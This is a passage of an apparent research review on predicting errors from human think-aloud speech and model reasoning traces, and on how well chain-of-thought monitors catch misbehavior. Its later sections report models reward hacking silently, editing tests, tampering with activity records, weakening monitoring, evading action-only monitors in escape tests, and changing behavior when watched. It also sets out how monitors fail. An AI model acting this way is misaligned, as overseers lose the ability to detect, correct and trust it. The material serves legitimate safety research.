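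The number of words people speak while thinking aloud is a poor guide to whether they succeed. In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 high school students to think aloud while looking for flaws in mathematical arguments. The eight students with high mathematical ability scored much better than the eight with average ability, but the groups did not differ reliably in how many words they spoke or in how many separate episodes of reading, analyzing and checking the researchers counted.

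A longer protocol also has more room for every kind of remark, including those that seem to predict errors. Zepeda and Nokes-Malach found that students who talked more also made more monitoring remarks (r = .59), so they divided the number of such remarks by the total. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) also adjusted for length in studying people who worked on a task with an AI assistant and then without it. Those who more often wrote out their thinking in messages to the assistant did better alone, with a correlation of about .3 after adjusting for how much they wrote. The amount of writing had no detectable relationship with performance once the researchers adjusted for thinking aloud. In a second study, using the game Connect Four, the correlation was only .18.

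### Testing predictions on new people and tasks

A feature can fit one set of protocols very well and still fail on the next, so researchers can develop a rule on some people and test it on others. Nasvytis and Fan did this with a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. They converted each utterance into a list of numbers representing its meaning and trained the classifier on some of their participants. When tested on the others, it distinguished solved from unsolved problems 72% of the time, after they allowed for the type of problem and its place in the sequence.

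This is the best evidence in these studies that what people say is related to success in new people. But the classifier was given speech from the whole attempt, including anything people said when they found the answer. People also learned immediately whether each answer they entered was right, and could then try again. The classifier may have relied on their reactions to being told they were wrong, which would not help predict an error in advance.

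Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to predict from what the chemistry students said before each step whether that step would be correct. They measured its success by the *AUC*, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen correct step as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.53 when it had only the student's last remark, and 0.57 when it also had the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

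The model was also much too optimistic. The students got about 36% of the steps right, but its average prediction was 69% with only the remark and 83% with the additional information. Borchers and colleagues used deliberately simple prompts and GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a current model with better instructions might do much better. Still, the additional information slightly improved the model's ranking of the steps but increased its overestimate, so designers of a monitor should check both how well it ranks steps and how far its predictions are from the actual success rate.

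Some features are easy to detect in new settings. In *Large Language Models Generalize SRL Prediction to New Languages* (SRL stands for self-regulated learning), Borchers, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to apply the same four labels to protocols from 26 American and German students. The classifier for realizing errors still worked when the researchers changed both the language and the subject, from chemistry to logic or the reverse, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.90. The classifier for announcing or describing actions fell almost to chance. So a program can recognize in several settings that a student has noticed something wrong, but only the study of ten chemistry students tested whether this predicts a wrong next step.

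The table below separates how well each feature has held up from how useful it would be for prediction.

| Feature | Evidence from new people or tasks | Use for predicting an error |
|---|---|---|
| No reconsideration and no reasons | Held in a second group of people; much weaker on mathematical problems | Fair on riddles with a tempting wrong answer |
| Never trying a necessary operation | One large experiment | Good only if the monitor knows what the solution requires |
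| Trying many moves | Found with both numbers and matchsticks | Unknown, because failed attempts lasted longer |
| Setting no subgoal | One experiment; weaker with other coding models | Weak |
| Never reviewing the approach | Many students; less common after a course that also improved their results | Promising, but not tested as a prediction |
| Few metacognitive remarks | Linked to poorer learning in several studies; the opposite during one problem-solving task | Poor for individual steps |
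| Saying that something is wrong or unclear | Linked to errors in some studies and to greater ability in others | Depends on who is speaking and what they do next |
| Number of words | No reliable link after researchers allowed for what people said | Poor |

A feature should count as reliable only if independent coders agree on it, it appears before the outcome, and it predicts errors in new people and on at least one new kind of task. None of these features has met all of those criteria. Failing to reconsider comes closest, but only on problems where most people have the same wrong first thought. Researchers now have enough material for a better test, since *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) includes 1,346 think-aloud transcripts, 507 of them successful, from people solving 30 different problems.

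## Which features of model traces predict errors

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues also gave 15 language models the 30 problems that people had solved while thinking aloud, which let them check whether the signs of failure in people's speech appear in model traces too.

### The same problems for people and models

Of the 30 problems, ten were story problems that required a calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were cases with several interested parties and no clear goal. In one of the diagnosis problems, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person, and the solver has to work out what is going on and what to do. The 236 participants solved about six problems each. Fifteen open-weight models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, each solved every problem once,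 which gave 450 traces.

GPT-4.1 then looked in every trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step or assessing one's own ability, and scored each as absent (0), partially present (1) or present (2). Longer traces contain more of almost everything, and the models wrote more than the people said (a median of 475 words against 326), so the researchers adjusted the scores:

adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words in the trace)

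The median trace was 368 words long. A score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace becomes about 1.7 after adjustment. The table gives the average adjusted scores for some elements.

| Element | People, correct | People, wrong | Models, correct | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| Reasoning forward from known facts | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Breaking the problem into parts | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.13 |
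| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge or ability | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Think-aloud reports from people who got a problem wrong were much less coherent than those from people who got it right. Wrong model traces were nearly as coherent as correct ones, with a gap about a fifth the size of the human one. Li and colleagues suggest that people's speech becomes less coherent when their thinking does, whereas a model may write consistent text by default, even when its reasoning has gone wrong.

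Planning, monitoring and self-assessment also made up a larger share of wrong human traces (25%) than of correct ones (17%), mostly because of remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." The table shows that the amount of self-assessment hardly changed, but its share grew because people who failed said less of everything else. The share of such remarks would therefore be more useful to a monitor than their number, which would be of little use. In models, the share of planning, monitoring and self-assessment did not differ significantly between correct and wrong traces.

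Incorrect model traces lacked checking most of all. They scored about a quarter as high as correct traces for checking steps, and less than half as high for judging overall progress. This suggests that a smooth trace with no checks is a stronger warning sign than one that sounds confused.

These results are tentative for several reasons. GPT-4.1 both coded the traces and graded the answers. When a problem had no definite answer, it marked a response correct if the response was at least as good as one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-4.1 is biased toward orderly prose, it could mark a rambling spoken answer as wrong and also code the same speech as incoherent. Two people scored some pilot traces to help develop the coding instructions, but the paper gives no figure for how well GPT-4.1's coding of the main traces agreed with human coding.

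The models also produced only about 90 wrong traces, compared with 836 from people. The 90 is an estimate from the averages, which imply that the models got about four-fifths of the problems right. And the comparison pools different problems and different models. Models checked much less on the open-ended cases than on the story problems, while people checked only slightly less. If models also failed more often on the cases, or if the weakest models rarely check anything, missing checks would correlate with errors in the pooled data even if they didn't help a monitor compare two attempts by one model at the same problem.

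Borchers and colleagues found a similar polish when they asked GPT-4.1 to write the next thing a chemistry student would say while thinking aloud. After a student said only "Two atoms," the model began, "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step," and went on to a complete solution. The researchers scored how similar in meaning each remark was to the one before it, with 1 meaning the same. The model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' real ones. When the model also had the problem and the tutor's feedback, it was even less like the students, scoring 0.44 higher.

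A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, did the same. It overestimated the students even more than GPT-4.1 had, predicting that they would get 82% to 91% of steps right. This is a narrow test, and imitating a student is a different task from solving a problem. Still, the results make it more plausible that coherence is a feature of models' writing style, and so a poor guide to whether the reasoning is going well.

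### Scoring a predictor

Researchers usually score predictors for model traces by AUROC, another name for the AUC in the study of chemistry students. For one correct and one wrong answer picked at random,

AUROC = P(the correct one gets the better score) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Anything below 0.5, the score for guessing, points the wrong way.

A sign can be much more common in wrong answers and still have a poor AUROC. According to *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which examined final answers and not traces, models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. For a yes-or-no sign like this, the formula reduces to

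0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.57

The paper's own figure, from a three-level confidence scale, is 0.56. Hedging is more than twice as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, but three-quarters of wrong answers contain no hedge, so a monitor that relied on hedging would miss most errors.

AUROC also depends on which answers are compared. If a test mixes easy and hard problems, any feature that reflects difficulty will score well, even if it can't distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem. Such a feature may be enough for deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer, but it doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at one problem.

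### Trace length

The simplest predictor is length, since wrong traces are usually longer. *U-Space* (2026) compared three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. But the two distributions overlapped too much to tell from length alone whether a particular trace was wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested length and other signals on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, using eight open-weight models (two Qwen3 models are each counted twice, with reasoning on and off). Length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) had reported 0.62 to 0.79 for other reasoning models, mostly on multiple-choice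 questions, which is within Althoubi's range for such questions.

According to that earlier paper, reasoning training makes length informative. But Althoubi found that length's best score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no such training. Perhaps length is informative there because mathematics problems differ widely in how much work they need, so length tracks difficulty. Length also transferred worse than any other signal in the study. Its AUROC fell in all eight models, by 0.08 to 0.22, when Althoubi went from MATH-500 to the other four benchmarks.

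Researchers can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing a trace's length with the usual length for the same problem. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models attempt about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times each, then subtracted each question's average trace length from the length of each attempt. For most models, the shorter attempts at a question were still more often correct, particularly on hard mathematics. The paper reports correlations, so we can't compare this result with the AUROCs.

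People may show the opposite pattern, taking longer when they succeed than when they fail. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and six reasoning models on the same items. On visual puzzles, those that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, though the correlations were small (0.16 to 0.30). But among attempts at the same puzzle, people spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models produced longer traces when they failed. On intuitive reasoning problems, wrong model traces were about 39% longer than correct ones. The pattern was unclear on a third task, about relations between things, where each model made only five to eight errors and the direction of the difference changed with the method of analysis.

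Wang's explanation is that people often give up when they see no progress, while models keep writing. Records of people's work on the visual puzzles partly support this. People made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter, so some people also worked hard and failed. Wang's evidence on models is weaker than Feng's because each model tried each item once, so the analysis had to compare different models.

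A monitor often can't know how long a model's traces usually are for a given problem, because that requires several earlier attempts by the same model at the same or a very similar problem. A developer running a benchmark has those attempts, but someone watching an agent do a new task doesn't.

### Abandoned steps and backtracking

Feng and colleagues suspected that length was a stand-in for something more specific, namely time spent on approaches that the model later gave up. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a graph of steps, much as Waterman and Newell had done for people, and mark the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. Then

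failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps

Among attempts at the same question, traces that spent a smaller fraction of their steps on dead ends tended to reach correct answers more often. For example, a trace with 16 steps, four of them on a dead end, has a fraction of 0.25. The pattern held for all ten models in both mathematics and science. Trace length and the amount of reviewing were less consistently associated with correct answers.

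Two experiments suggest that the dead ends themselves make errors more likely. In the first, the researchers generated 64 attempts at each problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction of abandoned steps. This improved accuracy on a recent mathematics competition by up to 10%, more than selecting by length or reviewing did. In the second, they removed the abandoned branches from wrong traces, and accuracy rose substantially. A model that writes "that doesn't work" still has the failed attempt in its input, and the attempt apparently continues to influence what it writes next.

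The fraction of abandoned steps is the most convincing predictor that uses only the text, since it predicted errors in every model tested and the researchers intervened on it. However, another capable model has to read the whole trace, including how it ends, to calculate the fraction, so the published result doesn't show that it can warn of an error in progress. A trace can also go wrong without any abandoned steps if the model commits to a mistake and never revisits it.

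Searching for phrases would be a poor substitute for the graph. According to provisional figures in *ARBOR* (2026), when Qwen3-8B gave up a line of reasoning on one task, it did so without stating this in its trace about nine-tenths of the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether backtracking and reviewing predict errors. In the comparison with people, correct model traces contained more backtracking than wrong ones. But in the much larger set of traces from the same study, backtracking was associated with failure on problems with a fixed procedure. Feng and colleagues found that models were usually less accurate in attempts with more reviewing, a category that includes both checking and going back. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception and did better on mathematics when it reviewed more.

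These results may be consistent. More capable models may review their work more and also make fewer mistakes, while a single model probably reviews more when its attempt at a question is going badly. More review would then predict fewer errors when comparing models, but more errors when comparing one model's attempts at the same question. A monitor could use this signal only with a baseline for how much that model usually reviews on that kind of problem. Expressions of confusion in people may work the same way.

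### Hedging words

Counting words such as "maybe," "wait" and "perhaps" predicted errors for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 because the count reflected trace length: longer traces contain more of every word. Althoubi found that the count had an AUROC of 0.81. Removing the part of the count that length could predict lowered the AUROC to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Hedging may still help predict errors on other tasks. After controlling for length, item and model, Wang found 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters in wrong traces than in correct ones on the visual puzzles. On the relational task, repetition and a narrower vocabulary were the stronger signs of error. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces. A monitor tuned to hedging on the visual puzzles could easily miss failures on the relational task.

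The words that signal doubt also differ between models. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which had models label classroom conversations, reports that words such as "might," "think" and "believe" were more common in the reasoning behind wrong labels. But *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) compiled separate lists of confident and uncertain phrases for each model, and one list of mostly confident phrases includes "I believe" and "plausible."

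*SELFDOUBT* proposes a ratio of hedging to explicit checking, so a doubt counts for less if the model goes on to resolve it. This is a sensible refinement because "wait" can introduce either a useful correction or a long confusion. The ratio also comes closer to measuring what seemed to matter in people, which was whether they acted on problems they noticed.

### Disagreement between repeated attempts

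A monitor can also ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This has no real counterpart in research on people, who remember their earlier answers. With eight attempts per problem, Althoubi found that agreement was the strongest single signal. Its AUROC for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on was 0.92 on MATH-500 and 0.81 on the other benchmarks, and for Qwen3-32B it was 0.94 and 0.83. Agreement was less accurate on the other benchmarks for seven of the eight models. A combination of six signals did slightly better than agreement on the benchmark used to build it, and no better on the others.

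Part of the shortfall on multiple-choice questions is unavoidable, because a lucky guess looks the same as any other guess. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of guessing correctly. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows a share K = (a − c) / (1 − c), and the highest AUROC that any signal from its own output can reach is

K/a + ½ × (1 − K) × c/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of questions correctly on a difficult four-option science test. By this formula, it answered only 18% correctly without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling was 0.735. Its actual score of 0.605 is therefore less bad than it looks.

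A more serious problem is that reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that gave the particular answer a. If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, C was 0.51 with reasoning on and 0.38 with it off. It was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. The weights were identical in each pair, so the difference came from the reasoning and not from a different training history.

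Comparing repeated answers can reveal errors that vary between attempts, but is likely to miss errors the model makes every time, such as those caused by a consistent bias or a misconception from training. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed, though the data came from students' coursework with incomplete records. Repeating a task is also expensive, and may be impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

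### Checking steps and reading activations

A monitor can use length, hedging and agreement to detect that something may be wrong, but not to identify the error. A monitor that checks each step could locate the error, and might catch a mistake that is short and confidently stated. But errors spread. If step 3 is wrong, step 4 may be wrong too, even if it follows logically from step 3. According to *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, by You, Xue and colleagues, current checkers often miss such inherited errors because the earlier mistake distorts their judgment of later steps. The paper's method judges each step using only premises that it has already verified.

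Even a perfect checker would not predict answers perfectly. On the longest problems in the experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, about 68% of correct answers and 6% of wrong ones came with a valid trace, which works out at an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.68 − 0.06) / 2 = 0.81

That is lower than what length achieved on some mathematics benchmarks, but the comparison understates how well the checker did. The longest problems were all equally long, so no predictor could score well just by detecting difficulty, and the wrap-around arithmetic made lucky answers common. For someone who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound, flagging a faulty trace is a success even when its answer happens to be right.

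Signals from inside the model don't depend on how the trace is worded. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures how uncertain a model is as it writes each part of a trace, then summarizes the shape of the uncertainty curve with features such as how steeply it falls. On school mathematics and simple logic problems, these features predicted whether five models would answer correctly, with an AUROC of up to 0.81.

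David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on activations and found that, after only a few tokens of the trace, they could predict whether the answer would be correct. The model has hardly had time to make a mistake at that point, so the classifier is probably detecting that the question is hard for the model. This would be a useful early warning, but it isn't evidence that the classifier can detect an error when one occurs. David also reports that the predictions got worse on harder questions and attributes this to a selection artifact, a change in which questions the comparison included.

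Internal signals don't necessarily generalize better than words. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC of a single model's uncertainty about its answer tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across benchmarks. When he combined answer probability with five other signals in Qwen3-8B, a high probability was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. He suggests that the trace has already committed a reasoning model to an answer by the time the model writes it, so the probability reflects the strength of that commitment.

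### Human features and their model counterparts

In this table, a feature carries over if it is associated with errors in the same direction in people and in models. This is a weaker requirement than predicting errors in advance, which few of these studies tested in either people or models.

| Feature in people | Counterpart in model traces | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent speech | Incoherent trace | Fails to carry over | Wrong model traces stay almost as coherent as correct ones |
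| A larger share of self-assessment | The same | Fails to carry over | No significant difference in models |
| Number of words | Trace length | Fails to carry over | No reliable link in people; longer traces are more often wrong in most models |
| No reconsideration or review | Few checks or reviews | Carries over in part | Wrong model traces check less across different problems and models, but often review more across attempts at one question |
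| Trying many moves | A high share of abandoned steps | Carries over | Held in all ten models; the human evidence is weaker because failed attempts lasted longer |
| Setting no subgoal | Not breaking the problem into parts | Carries over | More common in correct traces in both groups, but GPT-4.1 did all the coding |
| Saying that something is wrong or unclear | Hedging words | Carries over in part | Unreliable in both; in models, length explains much of it and the words vary |
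| Never trying a necessary operation | Never trying a necessary method | Untested | A monitor would have to know what the solution requires |
| Mentioning having seen the problem before | Recognizing a problem from training | Untested | In people, it went with correct answers |

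## How well monitors detect misbehavior from traces

People who fail to solve an anagram in a laboratory were trying to solve it, so researchers can look in their speech for dead ends, confusion or missing checks. Misbehavior may leave none of these signs, because a coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program can reason soundly and get the result it was aiming for. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) separates mistakes from unauthorized actions and unsanctioned strategies. To catch misbehavior, a monitor has to find an intention, such as a plan to edit the tests, or a hidden influence, such as instructions planted in a web page.

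Training may also have affected what the model shows in its traces. Its developers may have rewarded short or pleasant traces, and it may have learned that someone reads them. A monitor that predicts wrong answers well could therefore be poor at detecting misbehavior, so researchers test the two abilities separately.

### Three kinds of test

The most widely used tests come from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. The suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each evaluation, a monitor model tries to predict something about another model's behavior that the researchers can check.

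In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers make one change, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and compare the model's behavior with and without it. The monitor has to find evidence in the trace that the change influenced the model. The hint experiments have the same design, but here the researchers score the monitor as well as the trace.

A *process* evaluation uses tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list these ways, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. Ericsson and Simon had recommended much the same preparation for reading a person's think-aloud protocol.

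In an *outcome-property* evaluation, researchers can measure some property of the result directly, and the monitor has to predict that property from what the model wrote. In a coding task, for instance, researchers may be able to tell whether the model cheated on its tests.

Some of the evaluations involve no misbehavior at all, while others involve flattery, bias, or cheating and lying. The main score is

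g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it. The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating runs and clears 80% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing, even though the second would nearly always be right if cheating were rare. A monitor that flags runs at random can expect 0.25 at most, so a score of 0.5 is better than it looks.

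Intervention evaluations are harder to score, because the intervention has to have an effect before a monitor can detect one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's public tests to a new model, describes sampling 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. The researchers discard problems on which the intervention made no difference. They use some of the responses to choose the problems and the rest to score the monitor, because using the same responses for both would favor problems where the effect looked large by chance.

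*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises a deeper difficulty. The monitor is meant to detect answers that the intervention caused, but researchers can't observe what the model would have answered without it. They can estimate how many answers a hint caused but, as with the students who named Tide, they can't tell which ones.

### What the tests found

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. More capable models made better monitors. Monitors also improved when given more time to reason, and they improved faster if they could read the trace. OpenAI concluded that most frontier reasoning models of late 2025 were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

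The clear exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect flattery, on which monitorability was very low. This fits the hint experiments, in which many traces did not include a professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

Models that reasoned for longer tended to be more monitorable, even though longer traces are more often wrong. A long trace is a reason to doubt the answer, but it also gives a monitor more text in which to find a plan or something that influenced the answer.

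Reinforcement learning might reduce monitorability even if developers reward only the answer, because a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in penalized answers. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. These are only two runs, and OpenAI did not rule out that much larger ones would reduce monitorability.

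To study how model size affects monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. In general, a small model reasoning at length could nearly match a large model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a *monitorability tax*. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was far from the trend, so some of the pattern could be noise.

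In another experiment, OpenAI asked models a question after they had answered, such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" Direct questions like this led people to report influences that had no detectable effect, but they improved the monitoring of models, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. Much of the gain came from the new trace that the model wrote before replying. Monitors that saw only the reply gained less, and OpenAI infers that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user. AISI found something similar when it asked models about cheating they had attempted. Even when the models acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

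Asking a model about its behavior is therefore worthwhile if the monitor can read what the model writes before it answers. The answer alone deserves about as much trust as the shoppers' explanations of why they chose their stockings.

A monitor can fail even when a model needs to write out its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports intervention experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. It distinguishes several levels of necessity, and monitoring failed in some cases at three of them. METR, by contrast, had found almost no traces in which a model hid its use of a difficult clue, perhaps because its relaxed definition required only that the steps appear. A trace can include every step of a calculation without showing what prompted the model to do it.

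### Rating the traces themselves

All these tests require researchers to stage a situation and know the truth about it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, from October 2025, proposes a method that requires neither. A capable language model reads existing traces and rates how readable they are (legibility) and how complete they are (coverage). The researchers checked that the ratings fell when they damaged traces, and found high ratings for several frontier models on hard benchmarks.

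A developer can run these ratings on every new version of a model and would probably notice if its traces were turning into private shorthand. But a fabricated trace would also score well if it were readable and complete, and an intervention evaluation could expose it. The paper presents its method as a measure of how readable traces are by default and says developers still need to stress-test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

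### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good monitor will mostly flag innocent runs if misbehavior is rare. Let p be the share of runs that are bad, d the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged runs that are bad = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

As a hypothetical example, suppose one run in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good runs. Of the 1,089 flagged runs, only 90, or about 8%, are bad.

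The same monitor would have a g-mean² of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, which is excellent. In a test where half the runs were bad, 99% of its flags would be correct. The score depends only on the two rates, not on how common misbehavior is. Working out what share of flags would be correct in a real deployment also requires knowing how common misbehavior is there, which nobody knows well.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. A person would have to review about 12 flagged runs to find each bad one. A company could easily do that for a few agents with access to a power grid's control systems. A service with 100 million runs a day would get more than a million flags a day, so it would need another filter before human review.

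A second monitor with the same two rates, reading only the flagged runs, would flag 81 of the 90 bad runs and about 10 of the 999 good ones. Of the runs flagged by both, 89% would be bad, but the pair would miss 19 bad runs out of 100 instead of 10. This works only if the two monitors make independent mistakes. If both read the same trace, and it contains an innocent remark that sounds like a plot, both will probably flag it. A second monitor that checks something else, such as the model's actions or activations, is likely to help more.

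In this example, the monitor leaves 98,911 runs unflagged and 10 of them are bad, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance that a run is bad from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. If the model has learned to keep its plans out of its traces, though, d could be far below 90%, and the absence of a flag would be weaker evidence that a run is fine.

### Training that changes what traces show

Developers can unintentionally make misbehavior harder to detect from traces. Baker and colleagues (2025) warned that rewarding traces for looking good can make them less informative, because a model may keep misbehaving but stop writing about it.

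Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an estimate of the effect from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward depended partly on the trace. It looked for *reward hacking*, or earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Over the run, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

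If those features fairly measure the amount of hacking, silent hacks grew about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that pressure on the trace was responsible, though the evidence is only one pair of small runs. Even after the pressure, the traces contained mentions of nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

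Pressure to be brief seems to do less damage. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares models before and after training that shortens their traces. On seven tasks, the training mostly reduced faithfulness, defined as how much a trace helps a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. But models acknowledged biasing influences in the shortened traces about as often as in the originals. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much shorter the traces were than the original model's, not on their absolute length. A developer who wants to catch misbehavior might therefore tolerate some shortening, but one who wants to understand how the model reaches its conclusions might not.

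Training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that trains models to produce traces that retain as much information as possible about the output that follows. The researchers made some models hard to monitor, for example by compressing their traces or training them against a monitor, and the method restored much of the lost monitorability. It also made the behavior of unaltered models easier to predict on three safety benchmarks, both from their traces and from their activations. This complicates the advice to leave traces alone, because rewarding a trace for being informative affects it differently from rewarding it for looking harmless.

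### The position in late 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI tested *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or wording of its trace. Models struggled to do this, even when told that someone was monitoring them. This was encouraging because it suggested that they might also struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer or received more training after pretraining.

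OpenAI's November study was less encouraging. The researchers measured how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text each affected controllability and the ability to reason without a trace. They linked reasoning without a trace to perplexity and architecture. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability, which conflicts with the March result that further training reduced it. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability but conclude that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as developers make them more intelligent.

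Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability, because a model that could control its trace might never do so unless asked. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with scores on six of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations across 12 models. The relationship depended on the type of evaluation and on whether the researchers had asked the models to add something to the trace, change its style or leave something out. A developer that reports only controllability therefore leaves considerable uncertainty about how well its models can be monitored.

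The December 2026 report from AISI, which tests models before their release, covers the same two abilities. GPT-6 Astra solved much harder problems without a reasoning trace than any previous model had. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent analysis based on a broader set of tasks, estimates that the hardest problems the model can solve this way probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

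To test whether models can control their reasoning, AISI asked them to leave specified content out of it. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. This is somewhat reassuring because the most worrying schemes would probably require long reasoning. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content without being told to.

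Other results in the report strengthen the case for monitoring traces. When AISI told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, that many properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

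Google DeepMind itself has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports a drop in how much incriminating information the model's traces contain when it misbehaves. OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own activity records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. In those cases, though, the agents' reasoning remained transparent, so the traces contained evidence that a monitor could find. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

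AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further, predicting that within a year traces will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now relies on them for, and it criticizes OpenAI for having no promising backup. This forecast may be right about the most capable models on short tasks, but the evidence so far doesn't support such a definite forecast for long tasks. The experiments on training for informative traces also suggest that developers have options they have barely tried.

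### Knowing that someone is watching

Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which is a further problem for all these tests. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them they were being monitored.

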